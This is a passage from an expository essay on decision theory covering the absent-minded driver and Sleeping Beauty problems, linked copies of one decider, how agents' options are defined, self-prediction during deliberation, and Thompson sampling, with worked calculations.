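If he makes the change, though, he should also update his belief about where he is, because a driver who exits more often is less likely to have passed the first junction. The only policy he would not want to revise by this reasoning is to continue with probability 4/9. It earns 32/27 on average, or about 1.19, which is less than the original plan or even a fair coin would earn.

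Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning a trip and acting during it involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox. In their view, the driver at one junction controls only his choice there and must take his choice at the other as given. He also knows that he will reason the same way and choose the same at both. So he should look for a probability that is best at this junction, given that he uses the same probability at the other.

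Let c be the probability that he continues at the other junction. The chance that he is now at the first junction is 1/(1 + c), and continuing is worth more than exiting by (4 − 6c)/(1 + c). He should therefore continue with probability 1 if c is below 2/3 and with probability 0 if c is above 2/3, and neither probability matches c. The two actions are equally good only when c = 2/3, and continuing with probability 2/3 is then as good as any other choice. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, because a driver who gets past the first junction can expect 2 from the second. The driver therefore has no reason to depart from his plan.

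Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this solution themselves, and proved that a best plan always passes the test. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) finds the same agreement between planning and acting when an absent-minded person responds to someone else's offers. But a plan can pass without being the best, so the driver can't always use the test to find the best plan. In the example of the key, if you expect to look on the shelf in the morning, you have no reason to hide the key in the drawer, even if finding it in the drawer would be better.

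Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, raises another difficulty. If the driver is certain that c is 2/3, every choice at the present junction is worth 8/5, so he has no reason to prefer 2/3. It is then unclear how he can be certain that he will choose 2/3 at the other junction. This is a serious problem for a driver who starts thinking only when he reaches a junction, but less so for one who made a plan in the bar and only needs a reason not to change it.

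Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, questioned why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event, when he knows that he would face identical circumstances at the next junction. They also objected to setting aside the driver who has no coin, since agents don't always have a random device. Aumann and colleagues' test gives such a driver no answer, because he should exit here if he expects to continue at the other junction, and continue here if he expects to exit there. His best plan is still to continue at both, for a payoff of 1.

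### What the driver should believe about where he is

The puzzle is related to a disagreement about probability. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets the first awakening before the second. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because only one of her three possible awakenings follows heads. "Halfers" think the probability should still be 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake up.

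The driver's probability of 3/5 for being at the first junction is the one a thirder would assign. In his 2008 draft, Schwarz shows that if the driver reasons as a halfer and assumes that he will use the same coin at both junctions, each coin is worth exactly what it was worth in the bar, so the puzzle disappears. He later concluded that the issue was more complicated. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) combines the halfer and thirder views with evidential and causal decision theory, and finds that each of the four combinations leads to a different solution.

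Being a halfer also has a disadvantage for a Beauty who bets to make her wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Abramowitz (2025) shows in *Sleeping Kelly* that if Beauty is a halfer, but not if she is a thirder, someone can offer her a series of bets that she will accept one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Abramowitz also finds that the betting strategy that looks best to Beauty beforehand still looks best to her when she wakes.

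*The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, shows that a bet can be bad before the trip and good during it, even if the driver's plan should stay the same. A passenger rides with a driver who turns off at each junction with probability 1/2, and she is as forgetful as he is. She can buy a $30 lottery ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both junctions. The chance of that is one in four, so she should refuse a ticket before the trip starts. But if she can buy one at every junction she comes to, she should. She then holds one losing ticket half the time, two losing tickets a quarter of the time, and two winning tickets a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $5. She gains because she buys twice as many tickets on trips that reach the second junction, which are the only trips that can win. The driver has no such opportunity, because he collects his payoff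 only once per trip, however many junctions he sees.

This difference counts against the solution in *Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea, 2023). They let the driver be uncertain about both his final destination and the time, and rule out only the case in which he has already left the highway. The expected payoff of continuing with probability p is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. They argue that only a driver who follows this rule is safe from a series of bets that guarantees a loss. The formula may well be right for bets offered at each junction, but it gives double weight to trips on which he sees two junctions, although those trips pay only once. A driver who used p = 0.53 every night would average about 1.28, compared with the maximum of 1.33 at p = 2/3.

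Tewolde and colleagues describe two combinations of belief and decision theory that do give the driver no reason to revise a plan that was best beforehand. One pairs causal decision theory with a general form of thirding, and the other pairs evidential decision theory with a general form of halving. A causal driver asks whether he would gain by acting differently at this junction alone, while an evidential driver asks whether he would gain by acting differently at every junction that looks like this one.

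Both combinations can also accept worse plans. This matters in practice because, as Tewolde and colleagues show, finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A causal thirder would accept exactly those plans that no small change to the probabilities at a single information set improves to first order, so ordinary step-by-step optimisation can look for them. A program trained in this way may settle on a plan that it has no reason to revise but that is far from the best.

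### The Newcomb tension

The conflict between the bar and the road resembles Newcomb's problem, where you can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a smaller sum beside it. A predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it foresaw that you would take the box alone. Whatever the box holds, taking both gets you more, but people who take only the box end up richer. The LessWrong entry *absent minded driver dilemma* observes that the driver faces a similar problem without any predictor. His two decisions match only because his memory is poor.

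Cremin (2026), in *Sleeping Newcomb*, calls this conflict *Newcomb tension*. It arises whenever the best policy at the planning stage differs from the one a thirder would choose on the spot. He proves that an agent who can commit to a plan behaves just like one who cannot commit but wrongly believes, as a one-boxer might, that the present choice influences the others. He also proves that a single agent can always remove the tension by randomising. For example, the driver who cannot randomise plans to continue and then wants to exit. If he can randomise, he can plan to continue with probability 2/3, and he has no reason to change that plan.

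Randomising may not be enough to remove the tension when there are several agents. Cremin finds that the tension can persist if the pattern of awakenings differs between agents, because each agent's interests may then get a different weight at the planning stage than on waking.

The result for a single agent also depends on how the agent forgets. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the assumption that every decision point belongs to exactly one information set, so a driver can know where he is at the first junction but be unsure at the second. Board constructs a similar case in which the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best when the agent acts, and shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

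### Many copies of one decider

The drivers at the first and second junctions are much like two copies of one program, since neither can tell which it is and both will reason in the same way. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to learn what people like and installs a recommendation program on many phones, which stay out of contact for a day. If the program makes one fixed recommendation, every user sees the same thing and the company learns very little, so it is better for each phone to choose at random. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (2023) says that randomising can also help a team whose members don't know which member they are and so have to follow identical strategies.

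Whether it does help depends on how the copies' actions combine. Suppose that n copies each take action a with probability δ(a), and that exactly one copy's action will have any effect. Let wᵢ be the probability that it is copy i, and let Uᵢ(a) be the value of a if it is. The policy is worth

Σᵢ wᵢ Σₐ δ(a) Uᵢ(a) = Σₐ δ(a) Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a).

This is linear in δ, so one fixed action is best, for the same reason as in Savage's theory. It makes no difference that the copies don't know which of them counts. But the formula requires that the weights wᵢ don't depend on what the copies do. If someone looks at all the outputs and picks one, as in best-of-N sampling, the weights depend on the outputs and the argument no longer applies.

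If two copies both have an effect, the value is instead

Σₐ Σ_b δ(a) δ(b) U(a, b),

where U(a, b) is the value of one copy doing a and the other doing b. With k copies, there are k factors of δ in each term, and the value is a polynomial of degree at most k. Mixing can then beat every fixed action. Take the two actions worth 10 and 6 from the example of the faulty channel, and suppose that doing the same thing twice adds nothing, while doing one of each is worth 16. If each copy takes the first action with probability p, the pair is worth 6 + 20p − 16p².

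| Probability p of the first action | One copy has effect | Both copies have effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.625 | 8.5 | 12.25 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Several effective copies do not by themselves make mixing worthwhile. If the copies' contributions add up, so that two copies doing the first action are worth 20, the value is linear again and both should do that action.

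Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give one example where randomising helps and one where it hurts. In the first, two self-driving taxis can each serve a group of people going home or a group going to work. Serving both groups is worth 2, and sending both taxis to the same group is worth 1. If the taxis run the same program and can't tell themselves apart, their best policy is for each to toss a fair coin, which gives an average of 1.5. In the second, the groups are so large that each needs both taxis, so sending both to one group is worth 1 and splitting up is worth nothing. Tossing fair coins then gives an average of 0.5, the worst result of any shared policy.

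Their last example has ten robots. If all ten choose action a, they get a reward of 1. If exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, they get slightly more than 1. Any other combination gets them nothing. The robots could try for the larger reward by each choosing b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, but exactly one of them would choose b only about 39% of the time, so they should all choose a.

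Emmons and colleagues also prove that if no small change to the shared policy would improve it, no member of the team can gain by departing from it alone, even by a large change. This resembles Piccione and Rubinstein's result that the driver has no reason to abandon his best plan. But if the shared policy involves randomising, the team can do better, except in certain special cases, if its members make different changes together. The two taxis, for example, would get 2 instead of 1.5 if they had serial numbers and the lower number always served the people going home. A team that can tell its members apart should therefore use that information instead of randomising.

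### How a copy should reason

A copy still needs a way to find the best shared policy by itself. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes that copies should use only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and what they know about how their decisions are connected, without trying to work out the probability of being one copy or another.

He applies this to Sleeping Beauty, who at each awakening can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she buys at a price of x. After heads, she loses x once. After tails, she gains 1 − x twice. If she cares about the total, her expected gain is

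½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should pay up to two thirds of a pound. If she treats her awakenings as separate people and cares about their average gain, the two gains after tails count only once. Her expected gain is then ½ − x, and she should pay up to half a pound. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, but they agree about the coin and differ only in what they value.

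Armstrong calls any restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly reach a *linking*. A linking is *self-confirming* if the agents make it true by believing it. For example, two identical copies who believe that they will decide alike will do so, because they respond to that belief in the same way. If they believe instead that they will make opposite decisions, they will still decide alike, and the belief will be false. An agent that follows *anthropic decision theory* adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility given that linking.

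Armstrong notes that copies may also randomise, in which case they choose the same probability but may act differently. For the taxis, linking means that both serve the people going home with the same probability p. Each taxi then calculates an expected value of 1 + 2p(1 − p) and chooses p = 1/2. For the driver, if p is the probability of driving on, linking gives an expected value of 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, the plan he made in the bar.

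This reasoning can give better results than taking the other copy's choice as given. Suppose the two taxis are serving the large groups, and each expects the other to toss a fair coin. The result is then worth 0.5 on average whatever either taxi does alone, so neither has a reason to stop tossing. Taxis that follow anthropic decision theory compare shared policies and find that any fixed choice is worth 1. They still need a rule for choosing between the two groups, but because they are identical, any rule built into both will work.

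A causal decision theorist can object that one copy's choice has no influence on the other's. Armstrong answers that whoever made the copies would want them all to reason in this way, just as Beauty on Sunday would want her later selves to if she could bind them. This seems convincing for copies with a common goal but less so for selfish copies, and Armstrong finds that what selfish copies should pay for the coupon depends on how "selfish" is defined. For agents that aren't identical, he presents the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains, not as the ideal theory of choice. Such agents may also have to agree on how to divide their gains, and the theory has no rule for this.

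Decisions can still be linked when the deciders differ slightly. Armstrong supposes that each Beauty cares only about the common total, but has an even chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value, perhaps because she likes its colour. The Beauties can no longer assume that they will always decide alike, but they can still assume it when the price is below two thirds of a pound or more than 5 pence above that. This is enough to guide them at those prices.

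### Is the coin just another observation?

An agent that rolls a die and acts on the result could equally be described as a deterministic agent with one more input. It observes the roll and follows a fixed rule, such as "exit if the die shows 1 or 2, and otherwise continue". On this view, any agent found so far that seems to benefit from randomness actually benefits from observing the die.

The description is mathematically sound. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) models the driver this way, as acting on random events outside himself, and again finds that he should continue with probability 2/3. The linearity argument also still holds, since some deterministic rule for using the die is at least as good as any other policy. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves the related result that a randomised policy is never uniquely optimal if the agent may use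 any policy, but can be uniquely optimal among policies that need no memory.

The new description changes the explanation of why the coin is valuable. An agent with perfect recall gains nothing from an observation unrelated to anything it cares about. The driver can't learn from the die which junction he has reached, yet using it raises his expected payoff from 1 to 4/3, because the die can show different numbers at the two junctions and so lets a single rule produce different actions.

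So the signal has to vary between the occasions on which the agent would otherwise do the same thing, but it doesn't have to be truly random. Suppose a dashboard light is on at one junction and off at the other, and the driver has no idea which comes first. He can't tell from the light where he is. But if he exits only when it is on, he leaves at the first junction half the time and at the second half the time, for an average payoff of 2, which is better than he can do by tossing any coin. A signal that is always the same at both junctions, such as the result he wrote on his hand in the bar, doesn't help him.

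| Signal at the two junctions | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 1 |
| Independent | 4/3 |
| Always different | 2 |

It also matters where the coin comes from. Programs usually get their "random" numbers from a formula that computes each number from a stored value and then updates that value. Two copies that start from the same stored value will draw the same numbers. If the two taxis use such copies, their coin tosses will match and they will drive to the same group, for a payoff of 1. The forgetful driver can't use such a formula either, unless the stored value survives the trip from one junction to the next. If it does, and he knows what it was when he left the bar, he can tell from it whether he has already passed a junction, so he no longer needs the coin.

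## Choosing what to try rather than what to do (from 2002)

A driver who decides to exit may find that the steering has failed. The execution-channel formula handles this by assigning a value to the command instead of the turn, but it assumes that the agent can be sure of giving the command. Whether the agent can be sure of that depends on what its options are, and most work on rational choice treats the options as given.

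They are usually ordinary actions, such as going to see a film. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, objected that this leads to bad advice whenever the agent might fail to do what it chooses. The standard value of an action A is

EV(A) = Σ U(O) P(O | A),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. The probabilities are conditional on the agent's doing A, so the formula leaves out every case in which the agent chooses A and fails. Suppose you would rather see a film than read at home, but you can get there only by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The strike has no effect on the value of going to the film, because if you go, the bus must have run. Pollock calls the assumption behind this *action omnipotence*.

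In another of his examples, you can have $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes or $100 for wiggling the right one. Your right finger is paralysed now but may recover by then. Wiggling the right finger is the better action, but trying to wiggle it is better only if the chance of success is above one in ten. If the chance is 5%, the attempt is worth $5, so you should choose the left finger.

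### Putting a value on attempts

Pollock evaluates the attempt itself, including whatever happens if it fails, because multiplying the value of an action by its chance of success leaves out the harm done by a failed attempt. Suppose the right finger has a 12% chance of recovering, and a failed attempt hurts as much as losing $5. Multiplying gives 0.12 × 100 = $12, but the attempt is worth only 0.12 × 100 − 0.88 × 5 = $7.60, which is less than $10.

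An agent may also be unable to try an action. If you have watched someone burn a wooden block, you can't try to paint it red, since nothing you could do would count as trying. This is so even if the burning was a trick and the block is safe, as long as you believe it is gone. So an agent making a plan has to allow for what it will have and what it will believe when the time comes.

Multiplying again, this time by the chance of being able to try, gives wrong answers too. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Action A pays another $10 and is sure to succeed if you try it, but there is only an even chance that you will be able to try. Action B pays another $1 for certain. Half of $20 is $10, so A seems to be worth less than B's $11. But choosing A would leave you with $15 on average. The mistake is to discount the $10 that you would have had anyway. Pollock's formula discounts only what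 the attempt adds:

value of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing | can try A)].

This gives 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 for A and 1 for B.

The last term is conditional on being able to try because being able to try can itself be good news. Suppose you have one chance in a million of winning a $20 bill, and you are considering whether to turn a $20 bill around in your hand. You could try this only if you had won, so being able to try is good news worth $20. But you would have that $20 even if you left the bill alone, so the formula correctly gives trying a value of 0.

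Pollock proves that ranking actions by this formula is equivalent to ranking policies of the form "try A if you can try A" by expected value. His repair therefore gives a reason to have a fallback, but no new reason to randomise. If you will find out in time whether you can try A, then "try A if you can, and otherwise do B" is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 11 = $15.50, which is more than either policy alone.

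### Acts that only shift probabilities

Richard Jeffrey had allowed for failure in a different way in the 1960s. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes his idea as largely forgotten. Models of choice usually assume that an agent who chooses an option becomes certain of it. Jeffrey suggested that a choice may instead give new probabilities to several possible outcomes without making any of them certain. For example, a marksman can't simply choose to hit a distant target, but he can choose to make a hit 70% likely. Each of Jeffrey's options is in effect a row of an execution channel, such as the 0.9 and 0.1 for pulling the left lever.

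Schwarz thinks there is something deeply right about this, but asks how the agent can find out which rows it has. Suppose a robot's command to move left always fails if there is a glass wall in the way, and otherwise fails half the time if the floor is slippery. If there is a wall with probability 0.1 and, independently, a slippery floor with probability 0.2, the robot will move with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.81. If it learns that the floor is slippery, this falls to 0.45. A programmer could build in this calculation, but then the robot could never discover a third cause of failure. To learn when its commands work, it has to track them separately from their results.

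### Options as decisions

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, locates options in the agent's mind. In his example, a hiker called Jane comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, and crossing would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for turning back. Hedden concludes that something is an option for an agent only if the agent can do it and believes it can. He adds that two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Otherwise Jane and a twin who is too weak to cross would have different options, and neither could tell which set was hers.

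Ordinary actions don't meet all three conditions, but Hedden argues that decisions do. Jane can decide to ford the creek, to look for an easier crossing, or to turn back, and the danger of being swept away counts against deciding to ford it. Hedden draws on one theory that says you can decide to do anything unless you believe the decision would have no effect. If that theory is right, an agent who knows its own beliefs can tell which decisions are open to it.

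This also covers agents who expect not to carry out their own plans. Suppose an editor invites you to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be worth 10, declining 4, and accepting but never writing it 0. If you think there is only a 20% chance that you would write it after accepting, then accepting is worth 2, so you should decline, even though you are able to accept and write.

Pollock had already considered evaluating decisions and rejected the idea, partly because a decision can have consequences that the action lacks. Deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry and make him feel guilty, even if running would do neither, and he thought the anger and guilt had no bearing on whether he should run. Hedden thinks such consequences do count. If you believe that God punishes people who decide to skip church, but not people who oversleep, you have a reason not to decide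 to skip it, however pleasant a morning at home would be. Hedden seems to be right, at least about advice to someone who is deciding, because you can't choose to oversleep and so can't choose the pleasant morning without the punishment.

### When the decision itself can be altered

Hedden's view faces a problem if something can interfere with decisions. Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon who watches a person's brain and steps in if the person is about to make a particular decision. The demon's presence doesn't depend on the person's beliefs and desires, so two people with the same beliefs and desires might differ in which decisions they can make. Hedden answers that a person is no longer subject to the demands of rationality if a demon is ready to stop them in this way.

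Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, finds this too generous. Suppose you can decide to invest your savings, spend them on lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will alter your brain only if you are about to choose the woodchipper. You buy the lottery tickets. The angel has removed one of your options, but you still had no excuse for not investing.

Koon reports that Hedden later limited the excuse to cases in which the demon blocks the option that looks best. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp who would stop you from investing. Jumping into the woodchipper instead of buying the tickets would still be irrational. Koon admits the awkward consequence that if you freely buy the tickets without knowing about the imp, you have done as you ought, even though you passed up an option that looked better.

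Koon also gives an argument that doesn't involve demons. Making a decision takes time. For any agent, there could be another in the same mental state who is about to be struck by lightning and will die before deciding anything. That second agent has no options. If options depended only on mental states, the first agent would have none either, and neither would anyone else. So an agent's options must depend at least partly on things outside its mind. Koon prefers to treat options as complete combinations of the smallest movements the agent can control, and accepts that agents will sometimes be wrong about which of these they have.

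Schwarz raises two further problems for decisions. First, you can doubt whether you have the willpower to decide something, or even what you decided. Second, decisions as we describe them in words are too coarse. Jeffrey's marksman controls his posture so finely that he is choosing among thousands of ways to hold the rifle, but he couldn't win a prize for deciding on a specified set of joint angles, because he doesn't know which angles he is choosing.

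Schwarz solves this by adding a label to the agent's probability model for each internal state that can set its body in motion. The labels don't describe anything. When the agent chooses a label, it becomes certain of that label, and the corresponding state normally comes about. The agent assigns probabilities to everything else. The robot might learn from experience that it moves left 90% of the time when it chooses label X, and less often when the floor is wet. This is very close to the execution channel, with labels in place of intended actions.

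But suppose a demon makes you decide to turn right whenever you start to form a decision to turn left, and vice versa. If you have good reason to turn left, you will decide to turn right. Schwarz prefers to apply decision theory only to agents with full control over their decisions, which excludes some of the agents who are most uncertain about their own actions.

One could treat the decision the agent starts to form as the command, and the demon as part of the wiring. If the demon usually swaps decisions, an agent that has learned this should start to form the decision for the worse of two actions, just as it would choose the worse action over a channel that usually swaps them. This works as long as the agent controls which decision it starts to form. If the demon can also interfere with how the agent weighs the two actions, there is no earlier command for the agent to use instead.

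Merely suspecting that a demon exists also causes a problem. Suppose you think a demon may strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. This is surely a reason not to turn left. But given that you decide to turn left, the probability of being struck down is zero, because the demon would have prevented the decision. Schwarz calls this worrying. The calculation leaves out the danger for the same reason it left out the bus strike, so moving from actions to decisions only changes which failures the formula ignores.

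So the regress doesn't reach anything both certain and informative. Actions can fail, attempts can be impossible, and something can block or change a decision. An agent can be certain of Schwarz's labels only because they carry no information about the world. But an agent can choose well without certainty, as long as its reasoning affects what happens at some stage and it has reasonable probabilities for what follows.

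*Options as mentalia* (2026) instead defines options as courses of behaviour that an agent represents and takes to be feasible, so a hidden demon can only make the agent wrong about what will happen, not remove an option. But the account describes how people come to have the options they choose among, so it doesn't have to explain how someone could be obliged to do the impossible.

### Can an agent predict what it is about to choose?

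The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own decisions while it is still deciding, even if it is unsure what it will decide. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent isn't certain which of its present options it will take, from a strong one, that it has no probabilities for them at all. The dispute is mainly about the strong thesis.

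Spohn's first argument is about betting. If you think the probability of rain is 2/3, you should be willing to pay $10 for a bet that returns $15 if it rains, or $4 for one that returns $6. Now suppose the bets are on whether you will do A, when you would otherwise prefer B by $4. The first bet would earn you $5 if you did A, so you should buy it and do A. The second would earn you only $2, so you should refuse it and do B. The odds are the same, but you treat the bets differently, so no odds can represent your probability of doing A.

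Rabinowicz objects that this assumes you are certain to do A once you have bought the first bet. He accepts a weaker version of the argument, in which offering a bet makes A more likely and so changes the probability the bet was supposed to measure. But he thinks this shows only that bets are a bad way to measure such beliefs, not that the beliefs don't exist.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a second betting argument. Suppose you prefer A to B, and someone offers you a bet that pays $10 if you do A. You can buy the bet and do A, so you should be willing to pay any price up to $10. If that price measures your probability, you must be certain that you will do A. But according to Levi, you can't choose something you are certain you won't do, so B is not an option. The same reasoning would eliminate every inferior option in every choice, leaving a theory of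 rational choice nothing to rule out. Levi concludes that you should not assign probabilities to the actions you are choosing between.

Rabinowicz replies with the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but that doesn't mean he is willing to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Likewise, you may be willing to buy the bet and do A without being willing to pay $10 for the bet if there is any doubt that you will do A. Levi answers that this doubt can't arise, because an agent fully believes that an option will happen if it chooses that option. If the agent lacks that kind of control, it isn't choosing between A and B, and it may predict which of them will happen as it would predict anything else.

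This answer defends the argument only for options that the agent takes to be infallible, and Pollock argued that there are none. Levi claims only that an agent's probabilities for its own options are useless in deliberation, not that having them is contradictory. Spohn agrees, arguing that the agent will choose the option it likes best, however probable that option is.

Rabinowicz suggests two uses for an agent's probabilities for its own acts. They let the agent save time by not thinking hard about unattractive options that it is unlikely to choose, and they help to explain why the man who meets Death in Damascus keeps changing his mind. Schwarz's defence of causal decision theory in that case depends on the man's having such beliefs. James Joyce, who also defends causal decision theory, holds that beliefs about one's own acts do nothing to justify the acts, but that any plausible account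 of human agency needs them. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) disputes the main arguments for the strong thesis and proposes many further uses for these probabilities.

*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* concludes that much of the disagreement is about words. If a probability is defined as something an agent's choices reveal, Levi and Spohn are right, but it is easy to extend the definition so that they are wrong. This seems a fair assessment of the arguments from betting. If a probability instead measures how strongly the agent believes something, those arguments give the agent no reason to stop having beliefs about itself when it starts to deliberate.

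One can even picture choosing as a kind of uncertainty about who one is. An agent facing Newcomb's problem might not yet know whether it is a one-boxer or a two-boxer, and once it can say confidently which it is, it has already decided. Sleeping Beauty's uncertainty is different because she can't change which awakening she is in by thinking about it, whereas the agent's thinking settles which kind of agent it is. Levi and Spohn would let Beauty assign probabilities to which awakening she is in, but they wouldn't let the agent do the same for what it will choose.

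### What the agent may still be unsure of

If Levi and Spohn are right, the ban covers more than the agent's choice. Rabinowicz notes that it extends to any event E whose probability depends on whether the agent does A, because the agent could otherwise work backwards:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

Suppose you are about to pull one of the two levers, there is a one-in-ten chance that the wires are crossed, and you think the left gate will open with probability 0.58. Then your probability of pulling the left lever is (0.58 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6, but you were not supposed to have a probability for your own choice. The exception is a panel that swaps the wires half the time. The denominator is then zero, and you may say that the left gate has an even chance of opening, because your choice doesn't affect that chance.

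| Question | Can the agent have a probability while choosing? |
|---|---|
| Which lever will I pull? | No |
| Which gate will open? | Only given each lever, unless the levers make no difference |
| Are the wires crossed? | Yes |
| Which gate did my last pull open? | Yes |
| Which lever will I pull tomorrow? | Yes, if it doesn't depend on what I do now |
| How will a coin land if I toss it? | Yes |

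Comparing the two levers requires only the probability of each gate given each lever. Textbooks usually define P(E | A) as a ratio with P(A) in the denominator, but Rabinowicz points out that an agent can have the conditional probability without having P(A). The earlier calculations therefore still stand.

The absent-minded driver is a harder case. His probability of being at the first junction depends on how likely he is to continue there. If he takes his choice at the other junction as given, as Aumann and colleagues recommend, he can still have a probability for where he is. But if he thinks his two choices will match, that probability depends on what he is now deciding, so he can only say how likely he is to be at the first junction given each choice he might make. Armstrong's method for linked copies avoids this objection because it doesn't use the probability that the agent is one copy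 or another.

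## Posterior sampling and the feedback it depends on (1933, revived from 2010)

An agent that doesn't know which action is best can still assign each action a probability of being the best. With *posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling, the agent takes each action with that probability. Thompson (1933) introduced the idea in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*. He thought that even a little data could reasonably guide an action that could not wait for more. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) describes his problem as that of a doctor who wants to find out which of two drugs is better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. If she always gives the drug that has done better so far, a few unlucky results could make her abandon the better drug for good.

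The method attracted little attention until about 2010, when several studies found that it worked remarkably well in practice. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, list Microsoft, Google and Netflix among its users. For treatments that either succeed or fail, the procedure is:

1. For each treatment, use its past successes and failures to work out a probability distribution over its unknown success rate.
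2. Draw one success rate at random from each distribution.
3. Give the next patient the treatment with the highest draw.
4. See whether it works, update that treatment's distribution, and return to step 2.

If every success rate is equally probable at the start, then after s successes and f failures the distribution is a *Beta distribution* with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. Its mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Here is how the first three patients might go, with made-up draws:

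| Patient | Probability that A is better | Draw for A | Draw for B | Treatment given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.71 | B | Success |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 | B | Failure |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 | A | Success |
| 4 | 0.70 | | | | |

The doctor never has to calculate the second column. She draws from her posterior, so the chance that A gets the higher draw equals the probability that A is better.

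Russo and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example of three actions. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. An agent that always takes the action with the best average will probably never try the third again, although it could easily be the best. An agent that explores by occasionally picking an action at random will waste as many trials on the second action as it uses on the third. Posterior sampling picks the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

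*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on the method's expected regret that grows in proportion to √(KT ln T) for K actions and T rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds slightly more than doubles the bound, so the average regret per round falls towards zero.

### When no results come back

Suppose the doctor stops hearing about results after the third patient. She now gives A a probability of 0.7 of being the better treatment. If she gives A to the fourth patient, she makes the right choice with probability 0.7. If she uses posterior sampling, she is right only when her draw happens to match the truth, which has a probability of

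0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Sampling instead of always giving A lowers her probability of choosing the better treatment by 0.12. With feedback, this loss would shrink as she learned. If P is the probability that the favoured treatment is better and Q = 1 − P, the loss is Q(P − Q), which is 0.045 when P is 0.95 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99. Without feedback, P stays at 0.7 and the loss stays at 0.12 for every patient. Over a thousand patients, she should expect to give the worse treatment about 120 more times than if she always gave A. She estimates the success rates at 2/3 for A and 1/2 for B, so she should also expect 50 fewer successes. Drawing once and giving every patient the treatment drawn would have the same expected loss.

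Thompson knew that his rule did not minimise mistakes. In *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935), he looked for a gradual alternative to treating two methods alike up to some point and then rejecting one entirely. A patient might get A when B is better, or B when A is better. Thompson showed that the risks of these two mistakes are equal only if the share of patients who get A equals P, the probability that A is better. The total risk is then 2PQ, where Q = 1 − P. If P is 0.7, each risk is 0.21 and the total is 0.42. Always giving A carries risks of 0.3 and 0, for a lower total of 0.3.

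Ortega and Braun point out that people and animals often match probabilities in this way when they predict random events. If one light comes on 70% of the time and another 30%, they tend to predict the first about 70% of the time, although they would be right more often if they always predicted it. Ortega and Braun note that, unlike these predictors, Thompson's doctor doesn't know the success rates. But that ignorance is a reason to sample only if she can reduce it.

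### Exploring without a coin

Like the diner who tries unfamiliar dishes, an agent that gets feedback can explore without randomising. Suppose the doctor has two patients left. Treatment A is known to work 55% of the time, and B is new, with every success rate equally probable. B's estimated success rate is 50%, so it looks slightly worse. But if she tries it on the first patient and it succeeds, her estimate for B rises to 2/3, and she can use it again. If it fails, she can go back to A. The expected number of successes is

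0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108.

| Policy | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| Give A to both patients | 1.100 |
| Try B, and repeat it only if it succeeds | 1.108 |
| Posterior sampling | 1.074 |

The best policy explores and is deterministic. It is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that it has the highest expected utility under the agent's prior, taking into account what the agent will learn. Posterior sampling does worse than either fixed policy here, partly because it still randomises for the second patient, when no later patient can benefit from what the doctor learns.

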